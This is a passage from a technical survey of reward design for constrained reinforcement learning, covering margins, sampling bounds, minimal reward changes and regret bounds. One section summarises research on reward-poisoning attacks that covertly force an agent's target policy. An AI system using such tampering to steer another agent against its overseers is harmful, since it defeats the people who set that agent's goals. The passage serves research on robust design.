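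If all the vectors can lie strictly on one side, the problem has a positive separation, which is the smallest lead that a reward can guarantee when its absolute values sum to 1. Komanduru and Honorio instead require a lead of at least 1 and minimise the sum of absolute rewards, which is the same problem at a different scale. They prove that their reward still makes the policy optimal under the true probabilities if no entry of the vectors is wrong by more than half the separation. If no entry is wrong by more than a quarter of the separation, at least two thirds of the required lead remains. In their experiments, this program did better than Ng and Russell's at keeping the policy optimal under the true probabilities.

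The number of samples in their guarantee grows with one over the square of the separation, so halving the separation requires four times as much data. The guarantee assumes that the agent can reach every state from the start in one step with some minimum probability. It is very cautious, requiring about 750 billion samples for 12 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, a minimum probability of 1/12, a separation of 0.1 and 95% confidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) provides some evidence that the separation matters in practice too. In up to 160 trials per sample size on randomly generated problems, the separation strongly affected how many samples the algorithm needed to find a suitable reward.

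The condition is stricter than a designer needs because it requires a lead over every other action, including harmless ones. If two routes to the goal are equally good, the separation is zero. Requiring a positive lead only over forbidden actions avoids this, but an estimation error may then change which harmless route is optimal.

### Maximising the action gap for faster learning

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, maximise the smallest action gap over all states while keeping every reward weight between -1 and 1. They want a learner to find a target policy quickly, so they measure the gap against harmless alternatives as well as harmful ones. They also require the same gap under a smaller discount factor, which they call the subjective discount. If the target remains optimal when the agent looks only a few moves ahead, the agent should need less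 experience to learn it.

The choice of reward matters a good deal even among rewards with the same optimal policy. Sowerby and colleagues drew about 10 million random rewards for a small grid with lava, and only 5,000 of them made the target policy optimal. Q-learning found the target's actions at very different speeds under these 5,000 rewards. They then compared a computed reward with the usual one:

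| Reward | Each step | Goal | Lava | Correct preferences in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | -0.04 | 1 | -1 | 83,666 |
| Computed | -0.0223 | 0.6119 | -1 | 88,364 |

The last column shows the number of steps on which the learner ranked the target's action highest, averaged over 100 runs. The improvement is modest. The computed reward differs in both its gap and its subjective discount, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Across a range of computed rewards, learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount.

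A chain of 60 states shows how the gap depends on the reward. The agent starts at the left end and has to reach the right end, with γ = 0.95. Moving left at the start wastes one move. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, this mistake delays the reward and lowers the return by 0.95⁵⁹ × 0.05 = 0.0024. If every move has a reward of -1, the mistake adds one more penalty, which lowers the return by 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. Using both rewards gives a gap of 0.0509. In the experiment, the agent learned faster with the move penalty, whether alone or combined with the goal reward, than with the goal reward alone.

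Adding more rewards did not always help. A constant small advantage at evenly spaced subgoals slowed learning compared with the combined reward, while computed subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal sped it up. A reward that was non-zero in every state but had a gap near zero also did much worse than a computed one. Devidze looks for rewards that are non-zero in few places, keep the original optimal policies and still give the learner useful information early, but maximising the gap alone guarantees none of these properties.

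More recently, *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes rewards from data when the transition probabilities are unknown. The method first estimates the set of rewards between -1 and 1 that make an expert nearly optimal. This set always contains the zero reward, so the method then chooses the reward in the set with the largest gap between the expert and a poor policy, such as one that acts uniformly at random.

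This avoids a useless reward, but a large gap to a random policy does not guarantee a large policy margin. A random policy performs like a mixture of many deterministic ones, so the gap is an average, and the best violating policy may still earn as much as the expert. The method also sets the reward to zero for any action that does not appear in the expert's data. An expert who obeys the constraints never takes a forbidden action, so no forbidden action is penalised, and the margin must come from rewarding the expert's actions. To penalise violations directly, the designer needs examples of them or an explicit list of forbidden actions.

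### Rewards built from features

A separate reward for every state and action is impractical for a robot with millions of possible situations. The usual solution is to describe each situation by a few features, such as speed or distance to the nearest person, and make the reward a weighted sum of them. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals, so the problem remains a linear program. With 20 features, the program has only 21 unknowns (the 20 weights and the margin). It still has a constraint for every situation and action, or for every policy, which may be too many to write down.

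The designer can draw constraints at random and solve the program with those alone. A standard result for convex programs, the scenario bound, gives the number needed. If the designer draws

N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/β) + d)

constraints independently, where d is the number of unknowns, then with probability at least 1 - β the solution violates at most a fraction α of all constraints. For d = 21, α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, this gives

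N ≥ 200 × (6.91 + 21), or 5,582 constraints.

The number of samples does not depend on the number of situations. Reducing β to one in a million adds only 1,382 samples, but halving α doubles the total.

The term d appears because the designer chooses the weights after seeing the samples. Kim and colleagues give a similar guarantee, without such a term, for rewards that agree with sampled human comparisons. A bound without the term can hold in general only for a reward fixed before the comparisons are sampled. With more weights than comparisons, a reward chosen afterward may fit every sampled comparison and be wrong about most others.

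### What sampling leaves unguaranteed

If the designer samples uniformly from a million constraints, 10,000 may still fail at α = 0.01. The bound does not limit how badly they fail, and an agent that maximises reward tends to seek out the failures. In the shortcut example, leaving out the single constraint about waiting produces a reward that penalises reaching the goal, so the agent waits forever. An agent may therefore misbehave much more than 1% of the time even if only 1% of the constraints fail.

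Failures in unsampled states can also weaken constraints that were in the sample. Suppose the designer compares each action with the target's action, and in some unsampled states another action is better by up to e. The agent can then gain up to e/(1-γ) over the target policy. This may make a forbidden action more attractive, so a sampled gap of g guarantees a true action gap of only g - γe/(1-γ). With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this reduces the guaranteed gap by 0.45.

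Similar problems arise in planning when value functions are fitted with few weights. Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2012), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program*, show that the number of samples needed grows linearly with the number of weights and does not depend on the number of states. Their analysis assumes that states are sampled according to how often the optimal policy visits them, which the planner does not know beforehand. A reward designer knows the target policy, but sampling only the states it visits would miss the other states that violating policies visit.

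Desai and colleagues also let the solution violate some constraints within a budget, because rarely visited or odd states can otherwise distort the whole approximation. In Tetris, the resulting controllers were about ten times better. Such a relaxation may be a mistake for a constraint on behaviour, since a rarely visited state may be the reason for the constraint.

If the samples follow some other distribution, the error bound grows with the mismatch, which is generally uncontrolled (Lakshminarayanan, Bhatnagar and Szepesvari, 2017, *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes*). Dropping constraints can also leave the program without a finite solution. In reward design, limiting the weights to between -1 and 1 prevents this, but a bounded solution may still be unreasonable, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn about their own problem.

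### Extra margin between the samples

If the gap changes gradually between situations, a larger margin on the sampled constraints can ensure that the unsampled ones hold too. Suppose the gap changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every situation lies within distance r of a sampled situation where the gap is at least M, the gap is at least M - Lr everywhere. When the weights lie between -1 and 1, the designer can find a suitable L by adding up how fast each feature's contribution to the gap can change.

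The scenario bound helps to find r. For example, suppose a robot moves in a room of 10 by 10 metres, with positions sampled uniformly and α = 0.01. The positions where the constraint fails cover at most 1 square metre. A circle of radius 1.13 metres around any point covers more than 1 square metre of the room, even in a corner, so it contains a position where the constraint holds. If the gap changes by at most 0.2 per metre, the gap at any point is at most 0.23 smaller than at that position. Requiring a gap of 0.33 on the samples therefore guarantees a gap of at least 0.1 everywhere, with 99.9% confidence.

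This works much less well with more dimensions. In the room, the radius is 11% of the side length, but with six dimensions and the same α it is 71%, so the extra margin would have to cover changes across most of the range. Halving the radius in six dimensions requires an α 64 times smaller and therefore 64 times as many samples.

The assumption can also fail where constraints matter most. At the edge of a cliff, a small step abruptly changes the value of moving forward. The designer can treat the two sides of the edge separately, but then each side needs enough samples of its own. Otherwise, the constraint could fail everywhere in a narrow hazard that covers less than 1% of the room.

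### Adding the worst violator

The designer can use constraint generation to search for the constraints that matter instead of drawing them at random. The designer first solves the program with a few constraints, then finds the best violating policy under the resulting reward. If that policy comes closer to the target than the program's margin allows, the designer adds a constraint against it and solves again.

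The shortcut example takes two rounds when the only rewards are a goal reward G and a forbidden-cell reward F, and waiting forever counts as a violation. The first program contains only the constraint against the shortcut and returns G = -1, F = -1 and a margin of 1.09. Under this reward, the best violating policy is to wait forever, which beats the safe path by 0.81. After the designer adds a constraint against waiting, the program returns G = 1, F = -1 and a margin of 0.81. Waiting is still the best violating policy, but it is now worse than the safe path by 0.81, which equals the margin, so the search ends.

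Each round also gives an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable margin. The program's margin is the upper bound, because the program leaves out some constraints. The search finds the true margin of the current reward, which is the lower bound. The bounds were 1.09 and -0.81 in the first round and equal in the second. A designer can stop before they meet, as soon as the true margin is larger than ε. When the search is exact, this guarantee covers every violating policy, without excepting a fraction α of them or allowing a probability β of failure.

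The number of rounds is harder to predict than the number of random samples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues explain that a linear program's solution depends on only about as many constraints as there are unknowns (21 here), but nobody knows beforehand which ones. They report that, for value functions, no one knows how the quality of the solution depends on the number of constraints generated. The process eventually ends because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies.

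Ratliff and colleagues use the same type of search but change the weights gradually. In each round they add the loss l to the current reward and run an ordinary planner, which finds the policy that most violates the required margin. They then shift the weights towards the features of the example and away from those of this policy. With a fixed step size, the weights quickly get close to the best solution but may not reach it, whereas steps that shrink over time make them converge to it more slowly. The method works with any fast planner, so it can handle maps too large for a general-purpose solver.

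The search is easy with a loss for each forbidden action, because it only requires solving an MDP. For the policy margin, the exact search is NP-hard in general, but the designer can instead solve one MDP for each forbidden action. Some of the resulting policies may never reach the forbidden action, and constraints against those policies can make the computed margin smaller than necessary, or even zero. When there are too many states to solve the MDP exactly, a violator may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

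## The smallest reward change that keeps near-optimal policies admissible

The linear programs above choose rewards from scratch, so the reward with the largest margin may have little to do with the task. Often the designer already has a reward that describes the task well, apart from the constraints, and wants to change it as little as possible. The agent's ε then sets the margin that the changed reward must achieve. Finding the smallest change is easy if the designer has decided exactly which policy the agent should follow, but it is NP-hard, even approximately, if any acceptable policy will do.

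### Paying an agent to change its behaviour

An early paper on this problem, *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), deals with incentives. It describes parents who want their child to walk home from school, while the child would rather stay in the park. The parents cannot dictate the route, but they can add rewards to particular places, such as a snack on the way home. No added reward may be negative, each has an upper limit, and the expected discounted total that the child collects from them must stay within a budget. The child then plans with its own rewards plus the added ones.

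If the parents want a particular policy, a linear program finds the payments. Finding the best policy that their budget can buy is NP-hard. Zhang and Parkes prove this with the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. In their proof, the agent chooses whether to take each item. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the other party the item's value, so the other party must pay the agent that weight to take it. Choosing the best policy within the budget then means choosing the most valuable set of items within the weight limit. Their mixed-integer program solved problems with 16 states in about 20 seconds and those with 20 states in four to seven minutes, on a computer of the time.

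To prevent ties, Zhang and Parkes can also require a margin: in every state, the intended action's value must exceed that of each alternative by at least ε. The same margin helps when the parents do not know the child's rewards. They guess a reward function that fits the child's past behaviour, offer payments that would work under that guess, and watch what the child does. If the child does something other than what they intended, the guess was wrong, and so is every reward function in a cube around it with sides of ε(1-γ)/γ. At the values in their experiments, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.7, the side is only 0.0043, but a larger margin rules out more guesses. A heuristic that made the margin as large as possible needed fewer than seven rounds on average at every problem size.

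Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, return to the easier goal of inducing one policy chosen in advance. They give a linear program for agents with known rewards and a method of learning from the agent's responses when its rewards are unknown. They also extend the approach to partial target policies, which are closer to constraints because they leave some of the behaviour open.

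### Forcing one policy with a margin

An attacker who tampers with an agent's reward faces nearly the same problem. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study this attack in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*. Their attacker wants the agent to adopt a target policy and changes the reward as little as possible to avoid detection. The target policy's average reward per step must exceed that of every other deterministic policy by at least ε, a condition they call ε-robust optimality. They don't discount rewards, and they assume that every policy keeps visiting every state. When γ is close to 1, a loss of ε per step corresponds to a loss of about ε/(1-γ) in discounted return.

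Under these assumptions, the attacker only has to check the policies that differ from the target policy in one state. The conditions are linear in the rewards, so the attacker can find the smallest reward change by solving a convex program, which standard software does efficiently. This program always has a solution, but an attacker who can change only the transition probabilities may be unable to force the target policy.

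The size of the change depends on how much better the alternative policies are and how often they visit the states where they differ from the target. Suppose a policy that differs from the target in one state earns 0.2 more per step and spends a quarter of its time in that state. With ε = 0.1, the attacker has to lower its average reward by 0.3 so that it earns 0.1 less than the target. The attacker can do this by reducing the reward for its action in that state by 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, which doesn't affect the target policy. Doing the same for every such alternative gives a working attack, and its size is an upper bound on the smallest change that works.

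The lower bound is half the largest of these reductions, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the possible next states of different actions overlap. This number is zero if at least one pair of actions, anywhere in the environment, has no possible next state in common, so the lower bound is also zero in a typical deterministic grid.

In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) extend this work and conclude that, under mild conditions, an attacker can easily teach an agent any target policy. This is a security risk, but it is useful to a designer who has chosen a policy. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends poisoning to two-agent settings, where adversarial policies serve as the training-time attack.

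### Allowing every acceptable policy

Banihashem and colleagues reverse the attacker's goal. Their designer does not care which policy the agent follows, as long as it avoids forbidden actions and does well at the original task. Let R₀ be the original reward and R the new one. Every deterministic policy that is ε-optimal under R must be acceptable, or admissible in their terms. Among the rewards that meet this condition, the designer looks for the one that minimises

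‖R - R₀‖₂ - λ(1-γ) V₀^π(s₀).

The first term is the L2 distance between the rewards, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all states and actions. V₀^π(s₀) is the return of policy π under the original reward, and λ ≥ 0 weights this return. Because the agent may pick any ε-optimal policy, π is the one with the lowest original return.

The factor (1-γ) converts ordinary returns to the scale that Banihashem and colleagues use. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, losing 10 in ordinary return counts as much as a reward change of length 1. They scale visit counts the same way, to a visit frequency μ(s) = (1-γ)η(s), so the gap ε/μ(s) needs no conversion.

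A smallest reward change exists whenever at least one policy is admissible. This depends on counting a policy as near-optimal only if it loses less than ε. If a policy that loses exactly ε also counted, the designer would need a margin above ε and could always make the change smaller by moving the margin closer to ε.

Under the L2 distance, small changes to many rewards can add up to less than one large penalty. In the shortcut example with ε = 0.05 in ordinary return, a penalty of 0.14 on the forbidden cell is enough under this strict definition, and its distance from the original reward is 0.14. The smallest change adds 0.033, 0.029 and 0.027 to the rewards for the three moves on the safe path and subtracts 0.033 and 0.029 from those for the two moves on the shortcut. This gives the same margin at a distance of 0.068, though the reward is harder to read.

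This measure does not depend on how often the agent collects each reward. Zhang and Parkes's budget does, so it is more suitable when rewards are actual payments. Wu and colleagues' budgeted design, described earlier, also limits spending instead of trading it off against performance.

### A formula when actions do not affect the next state

The problem has a simple solution if the agent's actions affect its rewards but not where it goes next. Every policy then visits state s with the same frequency μ(s), so the designer can treat each state separately. For the designer to rule out a forbidden action in s, some allowed action must have a reward that is higher by ε/μ(s).

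Banihashem and colleagues prove that promoting the allowed action with the highest original reward requires the smallest reward change. If a designer promoted a worse allowed action, swapping the new rewards of the two actions would give a reward that also works and is no further from the original. In these environments, the policy that requires the smallest reward change to promote is therefore also the best allowed policy for the task.

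Their formula promotes this action over all others, including harmless ones. It caps the other actions' rewards at a level x and sets the promoted action's reward to x + ε/μ(s). Here x is the level at which the increase in the promoted action's reward equals the sum of the reductions in the others.

Suppose a state has one allowed action with a reward of 0.5 and one forbidden action with a reward of 1, and take ε = 0.1 on their scale. If the agent is always in this state, μ = 1 and the required gap is 0.1. The level x satisfies

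1 - x = x + 0.1 - 0.5,

so x = 0.7. The allowed action now has a reward of 0.8 and the forbidden one 0.7. Each reward has moved by 0.3, at a cost of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42. If the agent spends only a tenth of its discounted time there, the gap must be 1, and the cost rises to 1.06.

| Visit frequency μ | Visit count η at γ = 0.9 | Required gap | New allowed reward | New forbidden reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
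| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.75 | -4.25 | 7.42 |

With two actions, the smallest reward change has size (0.5 + ε/μ)/√2, where 0.5 is the forbidden action's original advantage and ε/μ is the margin. The advantage accounts for most of the change at states the agent visits often, while the margin accounts for most of it at states the agent rarely visits.

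Raising the allowed action's reward can require a much smaller overall change than using penalties alone. Suppose the state has four forbidden actions instead of one, each with a reward of 1, and the required gap is 1. The formula raises the allowed action's reward from 0.5 to 1.7 and lowers the forbidden actions' rewards to 0.7, a change with Euclidean norm 1.34. Using only penalties, the designer would have to lower all four forbidden rewards to -0.5, a change with norm 3.

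### Why allowing many policies is harder than forcing one

When actions do affect the next state, accepting many policies makes the design problem harder. To force one target policy, the designer requires it to beat every alternative by ε. If two reward functions meet this requirement, their average does too, which makes the problem convex. To allow many policies, the designer requires only that some acceptable policy beat every violating one by ε. The average of two reward functions that meet this weaker requirement may not meet it.

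The average of two working rewards can fail, even with a single state that has allowed actions A and B and a forbidden action C. Suppose the best allowed action must earn at least 1 more than C. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for the others works, and so does a reward of 1 for B and 0 for the others. Their average gives 0.5 to A and B and 0 to C, so the gap is only 0.5. The designer therefore has to search through separate regions of working rewards, potentially one for each acceptable policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

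Banihashem and colleagues prove that no shortcut avoids this search in general. Even with λ = 0, so that only the size of the change matters, it is NP-hard to tell whether the cheapest change costs at most ξ or more than

ξ √((|S||A|)^(1-p)),

for any constant p between 0 and 1, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. To give a sense of scale, this factor is 63 for 10,000 state-action pairs and p = 0.1. The result holds for any fixed ε > 0 and any fixed γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the designer cannot escape it by asking for a smaller margin.

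The proof uses the exact cover problem, which is to decide whether some k subsets from a list of three-element subsets cover all 3k elements. The corresponding MDP has a state for each element, with one forbidden action and allowed actions that lead to states for the subsets containing that element. Each subset state originally has a reward of 0. An element's forbidden action remains near-optimal unless at least one of the subset states its allowed actions lead to has a reward close to 1.

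Another state in the MDP prevents the designer from raising the rewards of all subset states. A forbidden action there leads to a random subset state, so the action becomes near-optimal if the subset rewards add up to much more than k. If k subsets cover all the elements, the designer can raise the rewards of exactly those subset states to 1, a change of size √k. Otherwise the designer has to change rewards in other states, and the MDP contains so many copies of these that the total change is far larger. Finding the smallest reward change would therefore solve the exact cover problem.

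This is a worst-case result, and it concerns only the reward that requires the smallest change. As before, the designer can always get a working reward function by rewarding the agent for following one admissible policy.

### Choosing one policy to enforce

Banihashem and colleagues replace the original problem with a surrogate in which the designer chooses both a reward and one acceptable policy π. Every near-optimal policy must act as π does in every state that π visits. The designer minimises the same combination as before, using the reward change and π's return under the original reward. Any solution satisfies the original constraint, because all near-optimal policies behave like π, which is acceptable.

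The surrogate can require a larger reward change because it also enforces the margin against allowed alternatives. Suppose the state with rewards of 0.5 and 1 has a second allowed action, also with a reward of 0.5, and the required gap is 1. The solution to the original problem leaves the second allowed action's reward unchanged, and the total change has size 1.06. The surrogate's solution lowers that reward to 0.33, and the total change has size 1.08.

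In general, the surrogate's solution exceeds the original optimum by at most

(ε/μ_min) √(|S||A|),

where μ_min is the smallest positive visit frequency of any state under any deterministic policy. The proof starts with the best reward for the original problem and a policy π that is optimal under it. In every state that π visits, it lowers the reward of each alternative action by ε/μ_min. This forces π, and since it changes at most |S||A| rewards by that amount, the length of the change is within the bound.

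The bound is often loose. In the three-action example, if the environment has only that one state, the bound is 1.73 and the actual difference is 0.02. For 12 states, four actions, deterministic moves and γ = 0.9, μ_min can be as low as 0.031. With the default ε, the bound is then 22, which is larger than any objective value in the paper's experiments.

Finding the best pair of policy and reward remains NP-hard, but the designer can now consider one target policy at a time. Rakhsha and colleagues solved a similar problem of forcing a target policy, but here some policies may never visit some states. Banihashem and colleagues therefore use a convex program that requires a separate gap for each alternative action a in each state s that the target visits. The gap is ε divided by the lowest frequency with which s is visited, among policies that take a in s and follow the target in all other states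 the target visits.

This avoids two earlier difficulties. Long detours to s no longer increase the required gap, because a policy that takes one has already left the target's route and lost at least ε. For the same reason, a forbidden action in a side room that the target never enters needs no gap. Late states on the target's route still need large gaps, even for harmless alternatives.

The program's solution always forces the target. The size of its reward change exceeds the smallest possible by at most the L2 norm of the vector of required gaps.

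### Bounds on the total cost

Banihashem and colleagues also bound Φ, which is the reward change plus λ(1-γ) times the original return that the agent gives up. Their upper bounds come from a simple way to force a policy. In each state the policy visits, the designer first raises the reward of the policy's action until that action is worth as much as the original optimal one, then lowers the reward of every other action there by the required gap.

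In one pair of bounds, D is the original return that the best acceptable policy loses compared with an unconstrained optimal policy. Converted to ordinary returns, the bounds are

(1-γ)(λ + (1-γ)/2) D ≤ Φ ≤ (1-γ)(λ + 1/μ_min) D + (ε/μ_min) √(|S||A|).

The other pair uses action values instead of returns. For each acceptable policy, one finds the visited state where its action falls furthest below the optimal one in original action value. Let Δ_Q be the smallest such shortfall that any acceptable policy achieves. Then

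(λμ_min + (1-γ)/2) Δ_Q ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + √|S|) Δ_Q + (ε/μ_min) √(|S||A|).

The lower bounds hold because changing every reward by at most c changes optimal action values by at most c/(1-γ). The designer must therefore change some reward by at least (1-γ)Δ_Q/2 to reverse a difference of Δ_Q between the values of two actions.

Both ranges are wide. With the 12 states above, λ = 1, D = 2 and Δ_Q = 1, the first pair of bounds places Φ between 0.21 and 28.7, and the second places it between 0.08 and 26.5. The ε term makes up most of each upper bound and does not appear in either lower bound. A designer who wants to know how a larger margin will affect Φ has to solve the program for their own environment.

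### Searching for a cheaper policy

Enforcing the admissible policy that performs best on the task may require a large change to the reward, so Banihashem and colleagues use a local search called Constrain&Optimize to look for admissible policies that require smaller changes.

1. Start with the acceptable policy that has the highest original return, and compute the cost of forcing it.
2. Go through the states it visits, beginning with those where its action falls furthest below the optimal one.
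3. In each state, temporarily forbid the current action, find the best policy that remains, and compute the cost of forcing that policy.
4. If the new policy has a lower objective value, adopt it, keep the extra prohibition, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when no single prohibition helps.

The search must end because each change leaves fewer policies. Its result is never worse than forcing the best acceptable policy, but it may miss a better policy that requires two changes at once.

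They compared the search with forcing the best acceptable policy and with QGreedy, which finds the acceptable policy that attains Δ_Q. QGreedy repeatedly finds the state where the best remaining allowed action falls furthest below the optimum, then excludes that state and all actions that may lead to it. It stops when the start state is no longer available and returns the best policy it has found.

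The tests used three small grids with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1 on their scale. Reaching a goal sends the agent back to the start, so a run never ends. The table gives the surrogate's objective, the reward change minus the scaled return. Lower values are better, and values can be negative.

| Environment | Unconstrained optimum | Best acceptable policy | QGreedy | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
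| Cliff | 0.27 | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Three goals | -2.04 | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | -9.54 | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

The unconstrained optimum, included for comparison, violates the constraints in all three environments. Even forcing this policy requires some change to the reward to create the margin.

In the cliff environment, the goal gives a reward of 20, every other move gives -1, and the agent must not enter the cells along the edge. The local search found nothing better than the best acceptable policy, which takes a longer path to the goal. QGreedy's policy moves back and forth between the start and the cell below it. No single action is very bad, but the policy never reaches the goal. It earns -1 on every move, so 1 of its total of 3.93 comes from poor performance and the other 2.93 from the change in reward.

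The second environment has goals worth 50, 10 and 5, and the constraint forbids the action that leads to the goal worth 50. The best acceptable policy heads for the goal worth 10, but enforcing it requires a large change to the rewards. The local search instead chooses a policy that heads for the goal worth 5. Enforcing that policy mainly requires offsetting the difference between 5 and 10, because the agent can reach the goal worth 50 only 20% of the time.

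In the third environment, the agent gets a reward of 10 for each move on grass, but the designer wants to preserve the grass. Each of the two goals gives 50. The best acceptable policy reaches the goal that the unconstrained agent would choose, but by a different path. The local search directs the agent to the other goal, which yields a lower original return but takes a smaller reward change to enforce.

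Whether these compromises are sensible depends on why the designer wants to limit changes to the reward. If the designer is paying the agent, or wants to stay close to a reward that took years to tune, it may be reasonable to accept a worse goal. If the reward is a table of numbers in a simulator, changing it takes almost no effort, and the designer should choose a larger λ. In the experiments, a larger λ favoured the best acceptable policy more than the policies found by QGreedy and the local search.

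Increasing ε requires larger margins and therefore larger reward changes. As ε increased, the objective worsened more for the best acceptable policy than for the two methods that consider the size of the required reward change when choosing a policy. The local search did at least as well as both alternatives throughout.

These experiments compare the costs of rewards that satisfy the constraints by construction. Banihashem and colleagues did not train agents on the new rewards to measure how far the agents fell short of optimal. Their algorithm works only when the states and actions fit in a table.

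## What large margins do to learning, and how to measure a learned policy's shortfall

In deep reinforcement learning, the designer does not know the ε or δ needed to calculate a margin from the earlier conditions, and either can grow with the penalty. The training program may shrink a large penalty before the agent learns from it. If it doesn't, the penalty can add noise that hides smaller differences. The designer therefore has to measure the trained policy's shortfall as well as calculate the margin.

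### Clipping and normalisation

Many training programs change the rewards before the agent uses them. DQN's developers, for example, clipped every Atari reward to between -1 and 1 so that the same settings would work in games with very different scores.

Suppose a fast route earns 0.09 more than a safe one but has a 0.01 probability of an accident, which carries a penalty of c. Ignoring discounting, the safe route is better by 0.01c - 0.09, so c must exceed 9 for the safe route to be optimal. With c = 100, the safe route is better by 0.91. If the program clips this penalty to 1, the fast route becomes better by 0.08. An agent that maximises the clipped reward perfectly takes the fast route, and a learning curve plotted from clipped rewards looks excellent.

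Reward clipping weakens a per-step penalty less than a single large one, because -1 per step in the failure state still adds up to a discounted total of -100 at γ = 0.99.

Return normalisation divides rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary, so multiplying every reward by 100 has no lasting effect. The normalised gap is the ratio of the gap to the spread of returns, and it behaves much like the relative margin. Suppose everything except accidents gives returns a standard deviation of 1, and the agent always takes the fast route. With c = 100, accidents raise the standard deviation to 10, so the gap of 0.91 becomes 0.091. With c = 1,000, the normalised gap is 0.0996, and no penalty can raise it much above 0.1. A harmless difference of 0.09 between two routes shrinks to 0.009 at c = 100 and to 0.0009 at c = 1,000.

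The scale also changes during training. Once the agent stops having accidents, the standard deviation falls back to 1, so the next accident measures 100 standard deviations instead of 10.

When the temperature is fixed, an entropy-regularised agent violates constraints less often as reward gaps grow. Normalisation removes this advantage too. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) lists typical settings for PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy network in small steps. The entropy bonus has a fixed weight of 0.01, but PPO normalises its estimates of how much better each action did than average. Multiplying all rewards by 100 therefore does not change the balance between reward and randomness.

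### A rare penalty as noise

An accident with probability 0.01 and penalty c costs 0.01c on average, with a variance of 0.0099c² and a standard deviation of 0.0995c. After n independent tries, the average has a standard error of 0.0995c/√n. To rank two actions with a gap of g, the agent needs each estimate to be within g/2 of the truth, by the 2δ condition. If two standard errors have to fit into g/2, the number of tries is

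n = 16 × 0.0099c² / g².

The agent has to resolve a gap of 0.01c to distinguish a route with this hazard from an otherwise identical route without it. The c² then cancels, so n is about 1,600 for every penalty. A larger penalty therefore increases the loss from an accident without making accidents easier to notice. The penalty has no effect until the first accident, and the agent has a 37% chance of completing 100 tries without one.

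Now suppose two routes have the same hazard and one earns 0.09 more. The penalty doesn't change this gap, so n grows with c². About 20 tries per route are enough at c = 1, but c = 100 requires about 196,000, during which the agent has about 1,960 accidents on each route.

The table combines this with the earlier choice between the fast and safe routes. It assumes that accidents are the only source of noise.

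| Penalty | Gap between safe and fast route | Tries to rank safe above fast | Tries to resolve a task difference of 0.09 under the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 158,400 | 1,956 |
| 18 | 0.09 | 6,336 | 6,336 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1,913 | 195,556 |
| 1,000 | 9.91 | 1,613 | 19.6 million |

Just above the threshold of 9, a larger penalty makes the constraint much easier to learn. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 cuts the number of tries by a factor of more than 80. Raising it to 1,000 saves only 300 more tries and makes every other decision under the hazard take 100 times as long to learn.

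This problem arises only where the agent cannot avoid the hazard. If it can switch to a safe route, accidents add no noise to its later choices on that route. A designer who knows that two actions carry the same risk can also leave the penalty out when comparing them. Estimating rewards and penalties separately and then adding them does not help, because the sum is as noisy as before.

### What a wider gap gains at a fixed reward range

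Theory also supports large gaps, if the range of rewards stays fixed. Without assumptions about gaps, the standard bounds on regret, the total return lost during training, grow with the square root of the number of runs. In *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019) proved bounds that grow only with the logarithm and hold after a finite number of runs. Going from 10,000 runs to a million multiplies the square root by ten but the logarithm by only 1.5.

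The result covers optimistic algorithms, which add a bonus to the estimated value of any action they have seldom tried. For an action with noise σ, the bonus shrinks roughly as σ/√n after n tries, so the agent needs about σ²/g² tries to give up an action whose value is g below the best. Each try loses g, for a total loss of about σ²/g. A larger gap g increases the loss per try but reduces the number of tries enough that the total loss falls.

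Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, have the sharpest version of this among the algorithms they compare. For undiscounted runs of H moves in which no run earns more than H, the main part of their bound is, up to logarithms, a sum of

min(H², Var) / gap

over all suboptimal actions in all states and at all times. Var is the largest variance that a run can have, given that it passes through a particular state. They also prove a lower bound that matches this sum up to logarithms.

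If every gap doubles while the range stays the same, this sum halves. The expected number of violations is at most the regret divided by the gap to the forbidden actions, so the bound on violations falls to a quarter. If the designer widens only the gaps to forbidden actions, the terms for harmless mistakes don't shrink, and the bound on violations falls by closer to a factor of two.

The lower bound depends on the variance of returns among runs that reach a given state, even when the variance over all runs is close to zero. A large random penalty in a rarely reached state can therefore slow learning there while barely changing the overall variance.

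Near-ties between harmless actions can also dominate the regret. The bound of Chen and colleagues has another term with the smallest positive gap in the MDP in its denominator. *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) cites an example where every algorithm of the usual optimistic type has regret at least on the order of the number of states divided by this gap.

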